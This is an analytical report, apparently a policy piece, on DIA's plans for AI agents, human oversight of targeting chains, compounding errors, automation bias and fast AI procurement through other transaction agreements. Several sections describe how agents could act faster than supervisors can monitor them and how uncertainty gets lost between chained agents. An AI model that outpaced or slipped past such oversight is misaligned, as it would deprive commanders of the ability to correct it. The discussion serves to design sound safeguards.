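DIA's first agents would probably do routine work in old databases, because Kinney intends to pair agents with legacy data before turning to mission-specific uses, Edwards reports. Kinney said in Tampa that DIA might build agents within about a year, or by August 2027. He expected agents working with other agents to be a focus over the next two to five years, or roughly 2028 to 2031.

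These stages may overlap, because the one-year estimate that DefenseScoop quotes covers "building agents and then agents-with-agents." None of the reports gives a condition for moving from one stage to the next, such as a maximum error rate for the first agents. If DIA has not set one, it could move on just because a year has passed.

Old databases are a sensible place to start. An agent might search the equipment database for the missile brigade under all three spellings, find that two records disagree, and leave a note for the person who maintains them, who can delete it if it's wrong. Letting the agent correct the records would be riskier, because other people would rely on the new figure before anyone had checked it. A mission-specific agent might watch for signs that the brigade is preparing to move, and draft a warning if it finds them.

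Kinney also expects analysts to build agents one day. According to AFCEA, he told the Bethesda audience that DIA was exploring AI tools that would let employees tailor their own courses, in addition to its three tiers of AI training. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June order that pushed agencies to adopt AI faster, calls for a shared AI curriculum that covers the technology's uses and limitations.

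Analysts would bring knowledge that a central team lacks, such as which office always files its reports two days late. But 200 analysts building 200 agents could easily recreate the "bespoke" projects that Kinney complained about in April. If one of the accelerator's specialists needed a week to test each agent, testing all 200 would take that person about four years. DIA could let analysts use untested agents in their own work and require testing only before colleagues rely on them.

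### Agents in a combatant command

Military staffs number their sections, with 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations, 4 for logistics, 5 for planning and 6 for communications. Kinney imagined a collection management agent exchanging messages with agents in the other sections, possibly including agents for fires, the military term for strikes with weapons such as artillery and missiles.

He didn't describe what they would tell each other. With the missile brigade, it might go like this:

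1. The collection agent finds no report on the brigade since Monday and requests a satellite picture. The picture shows vehicles under nets in a wood 40 kilometers from the garrison, and an AI model labels them "probably launchers."
2. The operations agent puts the launchers on the map and works out which American bases they can reach.
3. The logistics agent proposes moving fuel away from one of those bases.
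4. The planning agent revises the next day's plan.
5. The fires agent proposes the wood as a target.

A human staff might need several hours of calls and meetings to do this, and the launchers could have moved again by then. Agents might finish in minutes, which is the best argument for connecting them.

However, the word "probably" can get lost as agents pass information along. The intelligence community's official scale allows the word for likelihoods as low as 55 percent, so there could be a 45 percent chance that the vehicles are something else. If the operations agent's map has a field for location but none for likelihood, every later agent receives the location without the uncertainty. The officer who reviews the proposed strike then sees launchers in a wood, with no indication that the identification might be only slightly more likely than not. DIA could reduce this risk by requiring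 agents to include the likelihood and original source with every claim, and by rejecting messages that omit them.

### Kinney's rule about reversible effects

A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system act and can step in. Kinney said in Tampa that a human on the loop could be enough in missions where DIA can accept more risk. In "more irreversible mission areas" such as fires, he always wanted a human in the loop, even as the technology improves.

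This is a good starting point because it ties the amount of supervision to the harm a mistake could do. A missile strike would be just as hard to undo even if a better model made mistakes less often.

It is harder to say which actions are reversible, because that can depend on how soon someone uses the result. An analyst can correct an intelligence summary in seconds. But suppose an agent publishes a summary at 9:00 that puts the launchers in the wrong wood, an officer approves a strike based on it at 9:40, and the analyst watching the agent notices the mistake at 10:00. Her correction would come too late. The same mistake in an annual survey of foreign missile forces might have been harmless for months.

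So an agent's output is reversible only while a correction can still reach everyone who relied on it before they do something they can't undo. To apply that test, DIA would have to know who received each output and how soon they might act. The test would also imply that a human in the loop at the strike is not enough, because the officer can reject a bad target only if something she sees makes her doubt it, and in this example agents with a human on the loop produced everything on her screen.

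Some intelligence actions can't be undone, even when they don't involve weapons. If the collection agent points a satellite at the wrong valley on Tuesday night, DIA can't go back and photograph the right one as it was then. DIA can't take back a secret it has shared with an ally, and a question sent to a human source may expose the source. The collection agent could therefore search old requests with a human on the loop, but a person should give approval before it moves the only satellite that can see the garrison.

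A person on the loop also has to keep up with the agent. Friar and Payne (2025) warned in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a short overview written for the Pentagon, that agents might act faster than people could monitor them. If an agent takes one action per second and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand each one, she can follow only one in 20. DIA could give supervisors more time by holding certain actions in a queue for ten minutes, though this would give up some of the speed agents are supposed to provide.

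### Do the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons apply?

The Department of Defense's main rules on autonomous weapons probably don't apply to most of DIA's agents. Those rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't always require a human in the loop, so Kinney's rule for fires is stricter.

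Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets with no more human input after someone switches it on. Three senior officials generally have to approve such a system before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the military fields it. Some systems are exempt, such as some supervised ones that defend a base against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

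The directive covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to an agent that searches databases or drafts summaries, even if a commander later uses the summary to choose a target. The fires agent is harder to classify. A weapon system that identifies and ranks possible targets counts as semi-autonomous if an operator still selects what to strike. The Pentagon has to test such a system and review its legality, but doesn't need the senior approvals. If the fires agent were only staff software that recommended targets to people, the Pentagon could plausibly argue that it was not part of a weapon system, so the directive didn't apply.

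*Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap. Its proposed definition would cover any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The paper also describes the definition more broadly, as covering any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill." Kinney's collection agent would fall outside the definition itself but might fit the broader description, because its satellite request led to the strike proposal. Sending every such agent to three senior officials would be unworkable, but requiring testing and records for software that feeds targeting decisions would be reasonable.

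The rules may also have changed. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the January 2023 version as the latest, but in June the White House memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. No updated text seems to have been made public by 5 December 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from systems that recommend targets. If the update covers those systems, it could apply to agents much like the ones Kinney described.

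Congress may add its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put the "appropriate levels" wording into its draft defense bill in June, although the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The draft makes it more concrete by requiring that people can supervise and stop a system, and that the system record the data and logic it used to select targets. If this became law, investigators might need the logs of an AI agent that had supplied the data.

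Rules for AI in intelligence work, some of which are secret, probably matter more to DIA than rules for weapons. The White House memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. That guidance had prohibited agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers. The new memorandum called for a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex, so outsiders may not be able to tell exactly what DIA's AI agents are allowed to do.

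### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each step comes out right 98 percent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. If a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the chance of a correct result is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. A check after each step that catches and fixes half of the errors would make each step right 99 percent of the time and raise the chance of a correct result to 0.99^10, or about 90 percent.

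Kinney's example has several agents. If five of them each took ten steps, the numbers would be much worse:

| Chain | No check | Check that fixes half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 10 steps | 82% | 90% |
| Five agents, 50 steps | 36% | 61% |

An agent would need to be about 99.8 percent reliable at each step to get 50 unchecked steps right 90 percent of the time. Real agents can do better than this calculation suggests, because they sometimes notice a mistake and try again, and not every mistake affects the final answer.

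Real errors are also often correlated, because the agents may all run on the same language model, read the same outdated record, or receive the same mistranslated report. Correlation can raise the share of runs that succeed by concentrating the mistakes in fewer runs. In the extreme case where all ten steps fail together in 2 runs out of 100, the other 98 succeed.

But checking is much less useful when errors are correlated. A model that checks its own work will often accept a mistake for the same reason it made it. The check might then catch almost nothing, and the ten-step chain's success rate would fall back toward 82 percent.

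Checking one model's work with a second model from another company may help less than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A more independent check would use something other than a language model, such as a program that compares the launcher count with the database, or an analyst with a different source.

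Direct evidence also shows that teams of agents can do worse than one agent. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 180 combinations of models, team designs and tasks. Teams with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts at the same time. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every team design did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Agents that worked separately amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator managed them.

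The best teams in late 2026 are far more capable than the ones in that study. DIA shouldn't expect the same percentages, but the difference between the two kinds of task is still a useful warning. Asking five agents to search five databases at once is like the financial analysis. Kinney's example is closer to the second kind, because the fires agent depends on the map and the map depends on the satellite picture.

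*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Mert Cemri and colleagues, 2025) found failure rates of 41 to 87 percent in open-source teams of agents, again with models that are now old. The causes included unclear instructions, agents that ignored information from other agents, and poor checking of final results. Better models should help with all of these, but DIA would still have to write clear instructions and decide what counts as a finished job.

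### Pulling a faulty agent off the shelf

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and maps, would monitor agents continuously, its chief AI officer, Michelle Aten, said on the Tampa panel. If any behaved abnormally, staff would "pull them off the shelf," retool them and put them back into use, GovCIO Media & Research reports.

The agency is organizing its agents around individual tasks that experts have chosen for automation, which should make monitoring easier. An agent that only counts launchers doesn't need to open personnel files, so software can raise an alarm if it tries. But an agent that misreads a column in the equipment database could report the wrong number every day without setting off an alarm, because its queries would look routine. To catch this, someone has to compare a sample of its answers with the correct ones.

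Withdrawing the agent also doesn't correct the mistakes it has already made. If it has miscounted launchers for three weeks, the wrong figures may already be in dozens of reports, and other agents may have used them. The agency wants agents to be available across the intelligence community, so some of those reports could belong to DIA. To trace the errors, staff would need a record of every product that used the agent's output. They would also need people who could count launchers by hand until the agent was back in use.

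### How good a check is a person?

A human in the loop may not catch an AI's mistakes, because people often accept wrong advice from AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six medical cases and the option of consulting AI advice. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others.

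All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to judge its output critically. This suggests that DIA's training won't be enough by itself, though the study was small. A good model also gives bad advice in far fewer than half of cases. That would reduce the total harm but might make people less watchful, since an officer who has approved 300 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

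A little training might even make people more likely to trust AI too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. If DIA's workforce follows the same pattern, employees who have finished only the beginner tier may need the closest supervision.

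People can also lose the skill they need to check an AI agent's work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. Still, an analyst who hasn't counted launchers in a photograph for two years will probably be worse at noticing when an agent miscounts them.

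DIA could measure how well its people catch the AI's mistakes. Airport X-ray machines sometimes show screeners a fake weapon to test whether they are paying attention. DIA could put known errors into the AI's recommendations during exercises. If officers caught only 60 percent of them, the agency would know that human review was a weaker safeguard than it had assumed. Officers could also write down their own judgment before seeing the AI's, at least for the most serious decisions.

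### Kinney, Stanley and the number of targets

At the Bethesda summit in August, Kinney and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, disagreed about how much of this work people can keep doing. Kinney said he did not expect AI to replace human analysts, and he wanted every answer explained despite the black box problem. Stanley thought manual methods could not keep up and called automation "the only way forward," according to GovCIO Media & Research.

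Stanley supported this with figures from Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. He said the Army's fires school at Fort Sill still teaches that the cell coordinating fires for a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, can execute 13 or 14 targets a day. According to AFCEA, he said the rate in Epic Fury was "more than 1,000 a day", with a total of 13,000 in 38 days.

Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 342 a day, not 1,000. Stanley may have meant the busiest days, but even then the military could have exceeded 1,000 on at most 12 of the 38 days, and only if it struck very few targets on the others.

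An average of 342 is still about 25 times what the school teaches, but this compares a whole campaign with a single corps-level cell, and the reports don't state how many cells took part. They also don't separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff and aircraft, or state how many strikes hit the wrong thing. If 1 percent of the targets were mistakes, that would be 130 wrong strikes.

Human checking is more practical at the lower figure of 342 targets a day, though still not easy. One officer approving targets around the clock would have a little over four minutes for each, compared with about 86 seconds at 1,000 a day. Checking ten claims for each of 342 targets, at two minutes per claim, would take about 114 hours a day, or about 14 people working full time. That is a lot of people, but a military operating at this scale can probably provide them.

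The two men may agree more than their quotes suggest. Kinney is building a system to automate much of what analysts do, and Stanley was talking about keeping target information current, not about firing without approval. They differ over what to do when there is more material than people can check. Kinney's standard, taken literally, would mean waiting or using less AI, while Stanley would redesign the work so that people check less of it.

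Stanley has a strong argument, because doing this work slowly can also kill people. A building that was a barracks in spring may be a school by autumn, and an overworked analyst may not have updated the file. But a wrong automated update carries today's date, so an officer may trust it more than an old entry she would have known to question.

DIA could have agents look through all 1,000 target files each day and report which had changed. People would check those changes and every target a commander was about to strike. If 50 files changed, checking ten claims in each would take about 17 hours, or roughly a working day for two people. People would also have to check some of the files the agents had marked as unchanged, since a missed change would otherwise go unnoticed until someone chose that target.

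## How can DIA buy AI in weeks, and what checks does that remove?

DIA has bought some of its AI through other transaction agreements (OTAs), which most federal contracting rules don't cover. GovCIO Media & Research reports that these agreements let the agency acquire capabilities "in a matter of weeks, sometimes days" instead of months or years. The rules DIA avoids this way exist mainly to make companies compete and to let the government see what it is paying for.

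The name comes from the 1958 act that created NASA and let it enter into contracts, leases, cooperative agreements or "other transactions." In Tampa, Kinney linked the idea to the race to the moon, although the act passed about three years before President Kennedy proposed a landing. Congress gave a similar power to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in 1989 and later extended it to the whole department.

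Pentagon spending through other transaction agreements (OTAs) grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. In March 2025, the defense secretary made OTAs the default for programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, and a month later President Trump ordered a general preference for them. DIA was catching up with the rest of the department when Task Force Sabre began using OTAs again.

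### What the law allows

Apart from research, the Pentagon can use an OTA only for a prototype or for production that follows a successful one. But the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines a prototype project broadly, including a proof of concept, a pilot of commercial technology for defense purposes, agile software development or a demonstration that something is useful in operations. Putting a commercial chatbot on JWICS for the first time would probably qualify, but buying a finished product that needs no trial probably wouldn't.

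A prototype project also has to meet at least one of four conditions:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

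A company legally counts as "nontraditional" if, roughly, it has not done defense work in the past year under the government's full cost accounting standards. Microsoft qualifies, and received $1.7 billion through OTAs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. Most large AI companies would probably qualify too, so this condition is unlikely to stop DIA from using an OTA with any of them.

Large agreements need approval from more senior people. Above $100 million, the head of the contracting office has to find in writing that using an OTA is essential to the prototype's success. Above $500 million, the senior procurement executive makes that decision, and Congress must get 30 days' notice.

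### From a small trial to a large contract

Suppose 12 companies offer DIA a tool that matches different spellings of foreign units' names. DIA picks one for a $2 million prototype trial with 200 analysts, and the trial works. DIA can then give that company a $90 million production agreement to supply and maintain the tool for the whole agency, without asking the other 11 for a price. The law requires only that DIA chose the company competitively for the prototype and that the company completed it successfully, even if the original call for proposals didn't mention production.

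If the production agreement cost more than $100 million, one of a few senior Pentagon officials, not including DIA's director, would have to find it essential to critical national security objectives and notify Congress. A $90 million agreement would require neither the finding nor the notice.

A good reason to allow this is that a second competition could take months and end with DIA replacing a tool that works with one its analysts have never tried. But the first competition tested who could run the best trial for 200 people, not who would charge the least for the whole agency. The winner also has more bargaining power by then, because DIA has started to depend on its product.

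AI makes the problem worse because a rival that lost in January may have a much better product by September. The faster models improve, the stronger the case for both a quick first award and another look at the market before spending the $90 million.

The Pentagon's guide to OTAs offers a partial remedy. It recommends setting criteria for success, and prices for any later production, before choosing a prototype to produce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). But this is only a recommendation. Without such criteria, DIA could declare a prototype "successfully completed" based on little more than its own satisfaction with the result.

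Congress has since made it easier to skip the second competition. DIA's April 2025 call for AI prototypes was a commercial solutions opening, an open call for commercial technology. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) explains that, under the 2026 defense act, a company that wins such a call for a commercial product can be eligible for a production contract without further competition, and that contract can be an OTA.

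### Which checks fall away

GAO and the Congressional Research Service describe several differences between OTAs and standard contracts:

| Check | Standard contract | OTA |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Detailed legal requirements | Required "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Asking for bids | Formal, published procedures | White papers, oral pitches or whatever suits the project |
| Cost data | Cost accounting standards for many noncommercial purchases | Whatever the two sides negotiate |
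| Ending the agreement | The government can do so alone; the company generally can't | Negotiable; some let the company leave too |
| Protests by losing bidders | GAO or the Court of Federal Claims | More limited, and spread over more courts |

Ethics and national security rules still apply, so an OTA doesn't let uncleared engineers work on JWICS.

The missing cost data would matter most for a product built specially for DIA. One official who had used a production OTA told GAO that the government would have negotiated a better deal under a standard contract, because the company would have had to disclose more cost data. If DIA is buying the same chatbot that banks buy, it can compare prices instead, and a standard contract for a commercial product wouldn't normally require that data either.

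A company's right to leave could be more serious for DIA. If several thousand analysts rely on a chatbot and its supplier withdraws, the analysts lose it until DIA finds and approves a replacement. DIA can negotiate protection against this, but its negotiators have to remember to ask for it, because an OTA starts from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper."

Auditors also have less access. The law requires agreements worth more than $5 million to let GAO examine the participants' records, but it exempts companies that, in the past year, have had no other agreement giving the government audit access. That would exempt many of the newcomers OTAs are supposed to attract. DIA hasn't published the value of its agreements, so it is unclear whether the requirement covers any of them.

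A losing bidder can sometimes still protest. GAO generally considers only whether an agency should have used an OTA at all, while the Court of Federal Claims has accepted cases in which the OTA could lead to a later purchase. Kwastel and Murphy (2026), in *Expanding Other Transaction Authority*, point out that a rival could challenge an AI purchase because the Pentagon's regulation on OTAs is narrower than the law and refers to prototypes relevant to weapons or weapon systems. In *Telesto Group v. United States*, a case about an Army business system, the court noted that this argument might have succeeded, but the company had not raised it.

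A company that lost a competition for an analysts' chatbot could try that argument. Kwastel and Murphy, who work for MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, want the Pentagon to repeal the regulation and Congress to let the Pentagon buy finished commercial products through OTAs without a prototype. That would be quicker, but contracting officials told GAO that a similar proposal would require careful vetting, since no trial would show whether the technology met the Pentagon's needs. During a trial, DIA analysts would find out if an AI tool cited reports that didn't support its answers.

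### From a posted need to an award

DIA's main way to find new suppliers is NeedipeDIA, a web portal where it posts problems that it wants companies and universities to solve. It has versions on classified and unclassified networks. For the name-matching tool, the process would go roughly like this:

1. DIA posts the need. A sample submission described in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *NeedipeDIA Broad Agency Announcement* lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "Need 1."
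2. A company sends a cover sheet and a white paper of at most two pages. It explains what it wants to do, how people do the job now, what is new, who would care and what the risks are. It also gives a rough cost.
3. The people at DIA who have the problem, called mission owners, read the paper. If they are interested, they talk to the company and may ask for a demonstration.
4. DIA asks for a full proposal, negotiates the terms and signs.

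Two pages take a small company little effort to write, and the mission owners can reject a bad idea before anyone spends weeks on a proposal. But two pages can't show much about whether a tool would work on DIA's own data, so most of the selection has to happen in the later steps.

NeedipeDIA doesn't always lead to an OTA. The portal's general announcement, open until December 2028, supports contracts under the normal federal rules, according to IC News' *DIA updates NeedipeDIA BAA for 2026*. An amendment effective 29 December 2024 added OTAs "under specific conditions," which the published summary doesn't list. The portal also hosts the separate commercial solutions opening.

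DIA may also ask companies for ideas outside the portal. DIA's contracting office issued a *Request for Information* on an AI-powered platform that would make procurement faster. The office expected to award one or more OTAs, DIA's fast way of buying AI, for a prototype.

### The unnamed consortium

Kinney's other route is a consortium with the tax status of a charity, 501(c)(3). Edwards describes it as "recently formed." None of the reports names it or its members.

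A typical defense consortium is a group of companies and universities that specializes in a particular technology. The government pays a management organization, usually a nonprofit, to recruit members, do market research and send members the government's requests. DIA might send the manager its request for a name-matching tool on Monday and reach several hundred companies that day, without having to find them first.

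A company outside the consortium might never see the request. This does little harm to competition if joining is cheap and easy, but if joining takes three months and the request closes in ten days, only existing members can compete. DIA hasn't published the membership terms.

A consortium could also explain how an award might take only days. Some consortia have a base agreement with the government, and officials add each new project by modifying it. Much of the legal work would then be finished before DIA described the project, so a count of days starting from that description would exclude it. DIA's consortium could be structured differently, so this is a guess.

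### What the numbers measure

By 9 April 2026, DIA had completed six OTAs in about a year through Task Force Sabre, and the most recent took 40 days from request for information to award, Breaking Defense reports. By 12 August the total was eight or nine. If both counts began at the same time, DIA added two or three in four months. It hasn't published the companies' names, what they supplied or how many prototypes analysts ended up using.

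Forty days is fast compared with most other OTA awards. Among the 18 weapon projects in GAO's 2025 review, award times ranged from about one to 16 months. In an earlier GAO sample of 11 prototype OTAs, they ranged from 45 to 370 days. Even some of the OTAs for developing COVID-19 vaccines took eight months, though the quickest took 27 days. But Kinney gave an exact time for only one of DIA's awards, and it may not be typical. The "weeks, sometimes days" figure has no stated starting point, so the count could begin with the request for information or on the day DIA chose a company.

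These times only cover the period until DIA signs. The tool still needs the clearances and security approvals that JWICS requires. If those took 180 days, the first analyst would log in on day 220 with a 40-day OTA award, or on day 420 with a standard contract that took 240 days to award. The OTA would cut the time to award by five-sixths but the total wait by slightly less than half.

A prototype OTA that the Pentagon awarded in 2018 went much worse. It was for a new computer system to support background investigations, including those for security clearances. The agency in charge planned to deploy the system fully in 2019 but ran into several delays, and GAO found that the agency had no reliable schedule or cost estimate. The agency still awarded a production OTA in 2021 and had committed $324 million under it by April 2025.

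Saving 200 days is still worthwhile when AI models change within months. An agency that spent 16 months on a contract for a chosen model would probably start with one that its supplier had already replaced. Slow contracting also favors big companies, because a startup with nine months of cash can't wait 16 months for an answer. Officials told GAO that OTAs let them work with companies to decide what to build, which is useful when neither side knows yet what the AI can do.

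But DIA shouldn't need a new contract for every new model. If its agreement with a supplier covers later versions, or lets the gateway use other companies' models, the main delay will be security approval, which an OTA doesn't shorten.

### What the auditors found

The Pentagon doesn't know how often its prototypes lead to something troops can use. It committed more than $16 billion to prototype OTAs in fiscal year 2024. It can count the production OTAs that followed, but it has no reliable way to track prototypes that moved to standard production contracts. GAO checked 48 contracts that the Pentagon had reported to Congress as examples of this transition for fiscal year 2023, and found that only seven were. Officials blamed a field missing from the data request.

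Consortia make the records harder to follow. They received about half of the prototype money in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, and the federal database sometimes lists the organization that manages the consortium instead of the company that does the work. GAO found this mistake in 395 of 2,431 consortium records, or 16 percent. The database also shows that 94 percent of OTA money went to agreements with significant participation by nontraditional contractors, but not how much of the money those contractors received. An agreement in which a small AI company supplies one important component and a large defense company supplies everything else would count toward the 94 percent.

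GAO recommended that the Pentagon systematically track standard production contracts that follow prototypes and fully report which consortium members do the work. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. It had already agreed in 2021 to track consortium members, and new fields were added to the database for this in 2022, but a 16 percent error rate remained after those changes.

These findings don't show that OTAs produce worse results. GAO's detailed cases were Army and Space Force weapons, and none involved DIA. Officials told GAO that existing commercial products are usually less risky and may suit production OTAs better than new weapons do. That would favor DIA's use of OTAs for AI.

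The finding about staff may be more relevant to DIA. An OTA depends on the judgment of the official who writes it, and one part of the Pentagon turned down some requests for production OTAs because it lacked experienced people. DIA's officials may also have had little practice, since the agency went years without using OTAs and then completed eight or nine in less than a year and a half.

### Did DIA buy the platform this way?

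It isn't publicly known whether DIA used an OTA for the 90-day sprint. The platform would probably qualify as a prototype, since the legal definition includes agile development and new uses of commercial technology.

DIA probably did not start looking for a main supplier after the sprint began, because even at the 40-day pace, finding one would have used up almost half of the 90 days before any security approval. More likely, DIA already had the main software or contracts, or could add work to an existing agreement. The platform may have grown out of prototypes from the April 2025 call, which asked for several of the same parts. In that case, the 90 days would leave out the months DIA had already spent choosing suppliers and testing their software.

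## Why build this when the Pentagon already has other AI systems?

DIA may be building something the Pentagon already partly has. The department runs three large AI and data systems for its whole workforce. One of them, the Maven Smart System, is available on JWICS, the network where ChatDIA runs.

| System | Purpose | Network | Users | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Commercial chatbots for everyday work | Unclassified | Almost 1.7 million by July 2026 | The Pentagon's central AI office |
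| Maven Smart System | Combining intelligence and other data for commanders, including for targeting | Unclassified, secret, JWICS and others | Over 100,000 by September 2026 | The central AI office; Palantir built it |
| War Data Platform | Data analysis across the department | Unclear from officials' remarks | Unclear from officials' remarks | The central AI office, with the comptroller leading on finance |
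| DIA's platform | One set of AI services for DIA | Probably JWICS | Undisclosed | DIA |

Cameron Stanley runs the central AI office, which the Pentagon renamed from the Chief Digital and AI Office to the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.

### GenAI.mil is on the wrong network

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The site has recorded almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). That is roughly half of the 3 million or more people the Pentagon wanted to reach, though the count may include many who tried the site only once.

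The Pentagon has approved these chatbots for sensitive data only if it is unclassified, so their users can't ask about the missile brigade.

GenAI.mil may also be less flexible than what Kinney wants. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that one official with access complained that it had no API and that users couldn't build agents or connect it to their inboxes. The official, who spoke anonymously, pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and estimated that 20 minutes with it accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. That is one person's impression, and other parts of the department do have tools for building agents. Still, DIA has good reason to build its own chatbot for classified information, but little reason to do so for travel forms and training schedules.

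### Maven is the closer competitor

Maven came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. The current system, from the software company Palantir, puts intelligence and sensor data on one screen. A user can identify a target, compare ways to respond and follow the result without switching programs (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). The Joint Staff, the combatant commands and parts of the intelligence community use it.

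James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the campaign against Iran began (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record (an established program with its own place in the budget) by the end of the fiscal year. The Marine Corps widened its Maven licensing on 1 October (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

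In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) reports that Stanley, who is in charge of Maven, credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" systems that the military had used to analyze data. His count is loose, but he describes much the same goal as Kinney does. Maven has also moved into logistics, munitions and budgeting.

Andrew Mapes, Stanley's deputy, said in April that the Pentagon had rapidly expanded Maven over the past year on its unclassified and secret networks and on JWICS, according to AFCEA's *Promoting Faith in AI for National Security*. An intelligence officer at Indo-Pacific Command could therefore have both Maven and ChatDIA open on the same computer. The officer would naturally use Maven to see the brigade on a map next to the American bases it threatens, and ChatDIA to ask what DIA's reports say about it. But the two systems overlap, because Maven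 has also used language models to sort and analyze intelligence.

The War Data Platform is harder to compare. It began in 2021 as Advana, a tool for financial audits, and grew into the department's general system for data and analytics, with a space for intelligence and security work. Mapes said his office was modernizing the underlying data and deciding which applications to keep. Its overlap with DIA's platform depends on which intelligence datasets it contains, and Mapes didn't list them.

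### Why DIA might want its own

One reason is timing. ChatDIA was reportedly the first chatbot of its kind on JWICS, so DIA would have lost time waiting for a proven alternative.

DIA also does a different job from most Maven users. An officer planning a strike needs to know where the launchers are now. A DIA analyst may have to publish a judgment for readers in several agencies, with sources that meet the intelligence community's analytic standards. If a system shows a launcher as a dot on a map, the analyst still needs to know who reported it, when, and whether anyone disagreed.

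The best argument for a separate DIA platform is probably that DIA holds reports most of Maven's 100,000 users aren't allowed to read. If DIA loaded the human source's report about Tuesday night into Maven and someone set the permissions wrong, far more people could see it than if it had stayed in a DIA system. DIA could instead keep the report and send Maven only the conclusion that the brigade had probably moved.

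Using Maven would also tie DIA more closely to Palantir, but Kinney wants a platform with parts that DIA can replace. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to more than $1 billion in 2025.

These arguments are good reasons for DIA to control its data and set its own rules, but weaker reasons to build a separate platform. Maven already runs in special access programs, which restrict information more tightly than an ordinary top-secret clearance does, so it can presumably enforce strict limits. Palantir or the central AI office could also add a source and date to every dot.

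### What a second platform could cost

Kinney wanted to end custom-built, isolated projects. A single platform would do that inside DIA, but an officer at Indo-Pacific Command who already uses Maven would have one more system to check.

Suppose the old equipment database lists eight launchers, and on Monday a DIA analyst corrects it to six. If Maven took a copy the previous Friday, its users will still see eight. The officer planning a strike and the analyst advising her will then have different numbers, both apparently from DIA.

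The two systems could also duplicate the most time-consuming work, preparing each dataset. At the illustrative 12 weeks per dataset, DIA would need 240 weeks of work to prepare 20 datasets. If Maven's engineers separately prepared the same 20, the total would double to 480 weeks, and DIA would have to keep two sets of permissions correct.

Computing power is also scarce. Mazol called it one of the department's biggest challenges, because the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data center. In September he was asking Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program of secure data centers. Even if DIA never trains a model, its platform needs secure computers to process every question about the brigade.

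DIA's plan to let analysts build agents could also duplicate existing work. The central AI office has an agent builder that requires little or no programming and is open to the intelligence community. Robert Malpass, the office's deputy for intelligence, said in April that the builder had produced 100,000 agent tools, AFCEA reports. That figure doesn't show how many are still in use, and many may be near-identical document summarizers. Even so, DIA should have a specific reason to build another agent builder, such as a missing feature or a network the existing one doesn't reach.

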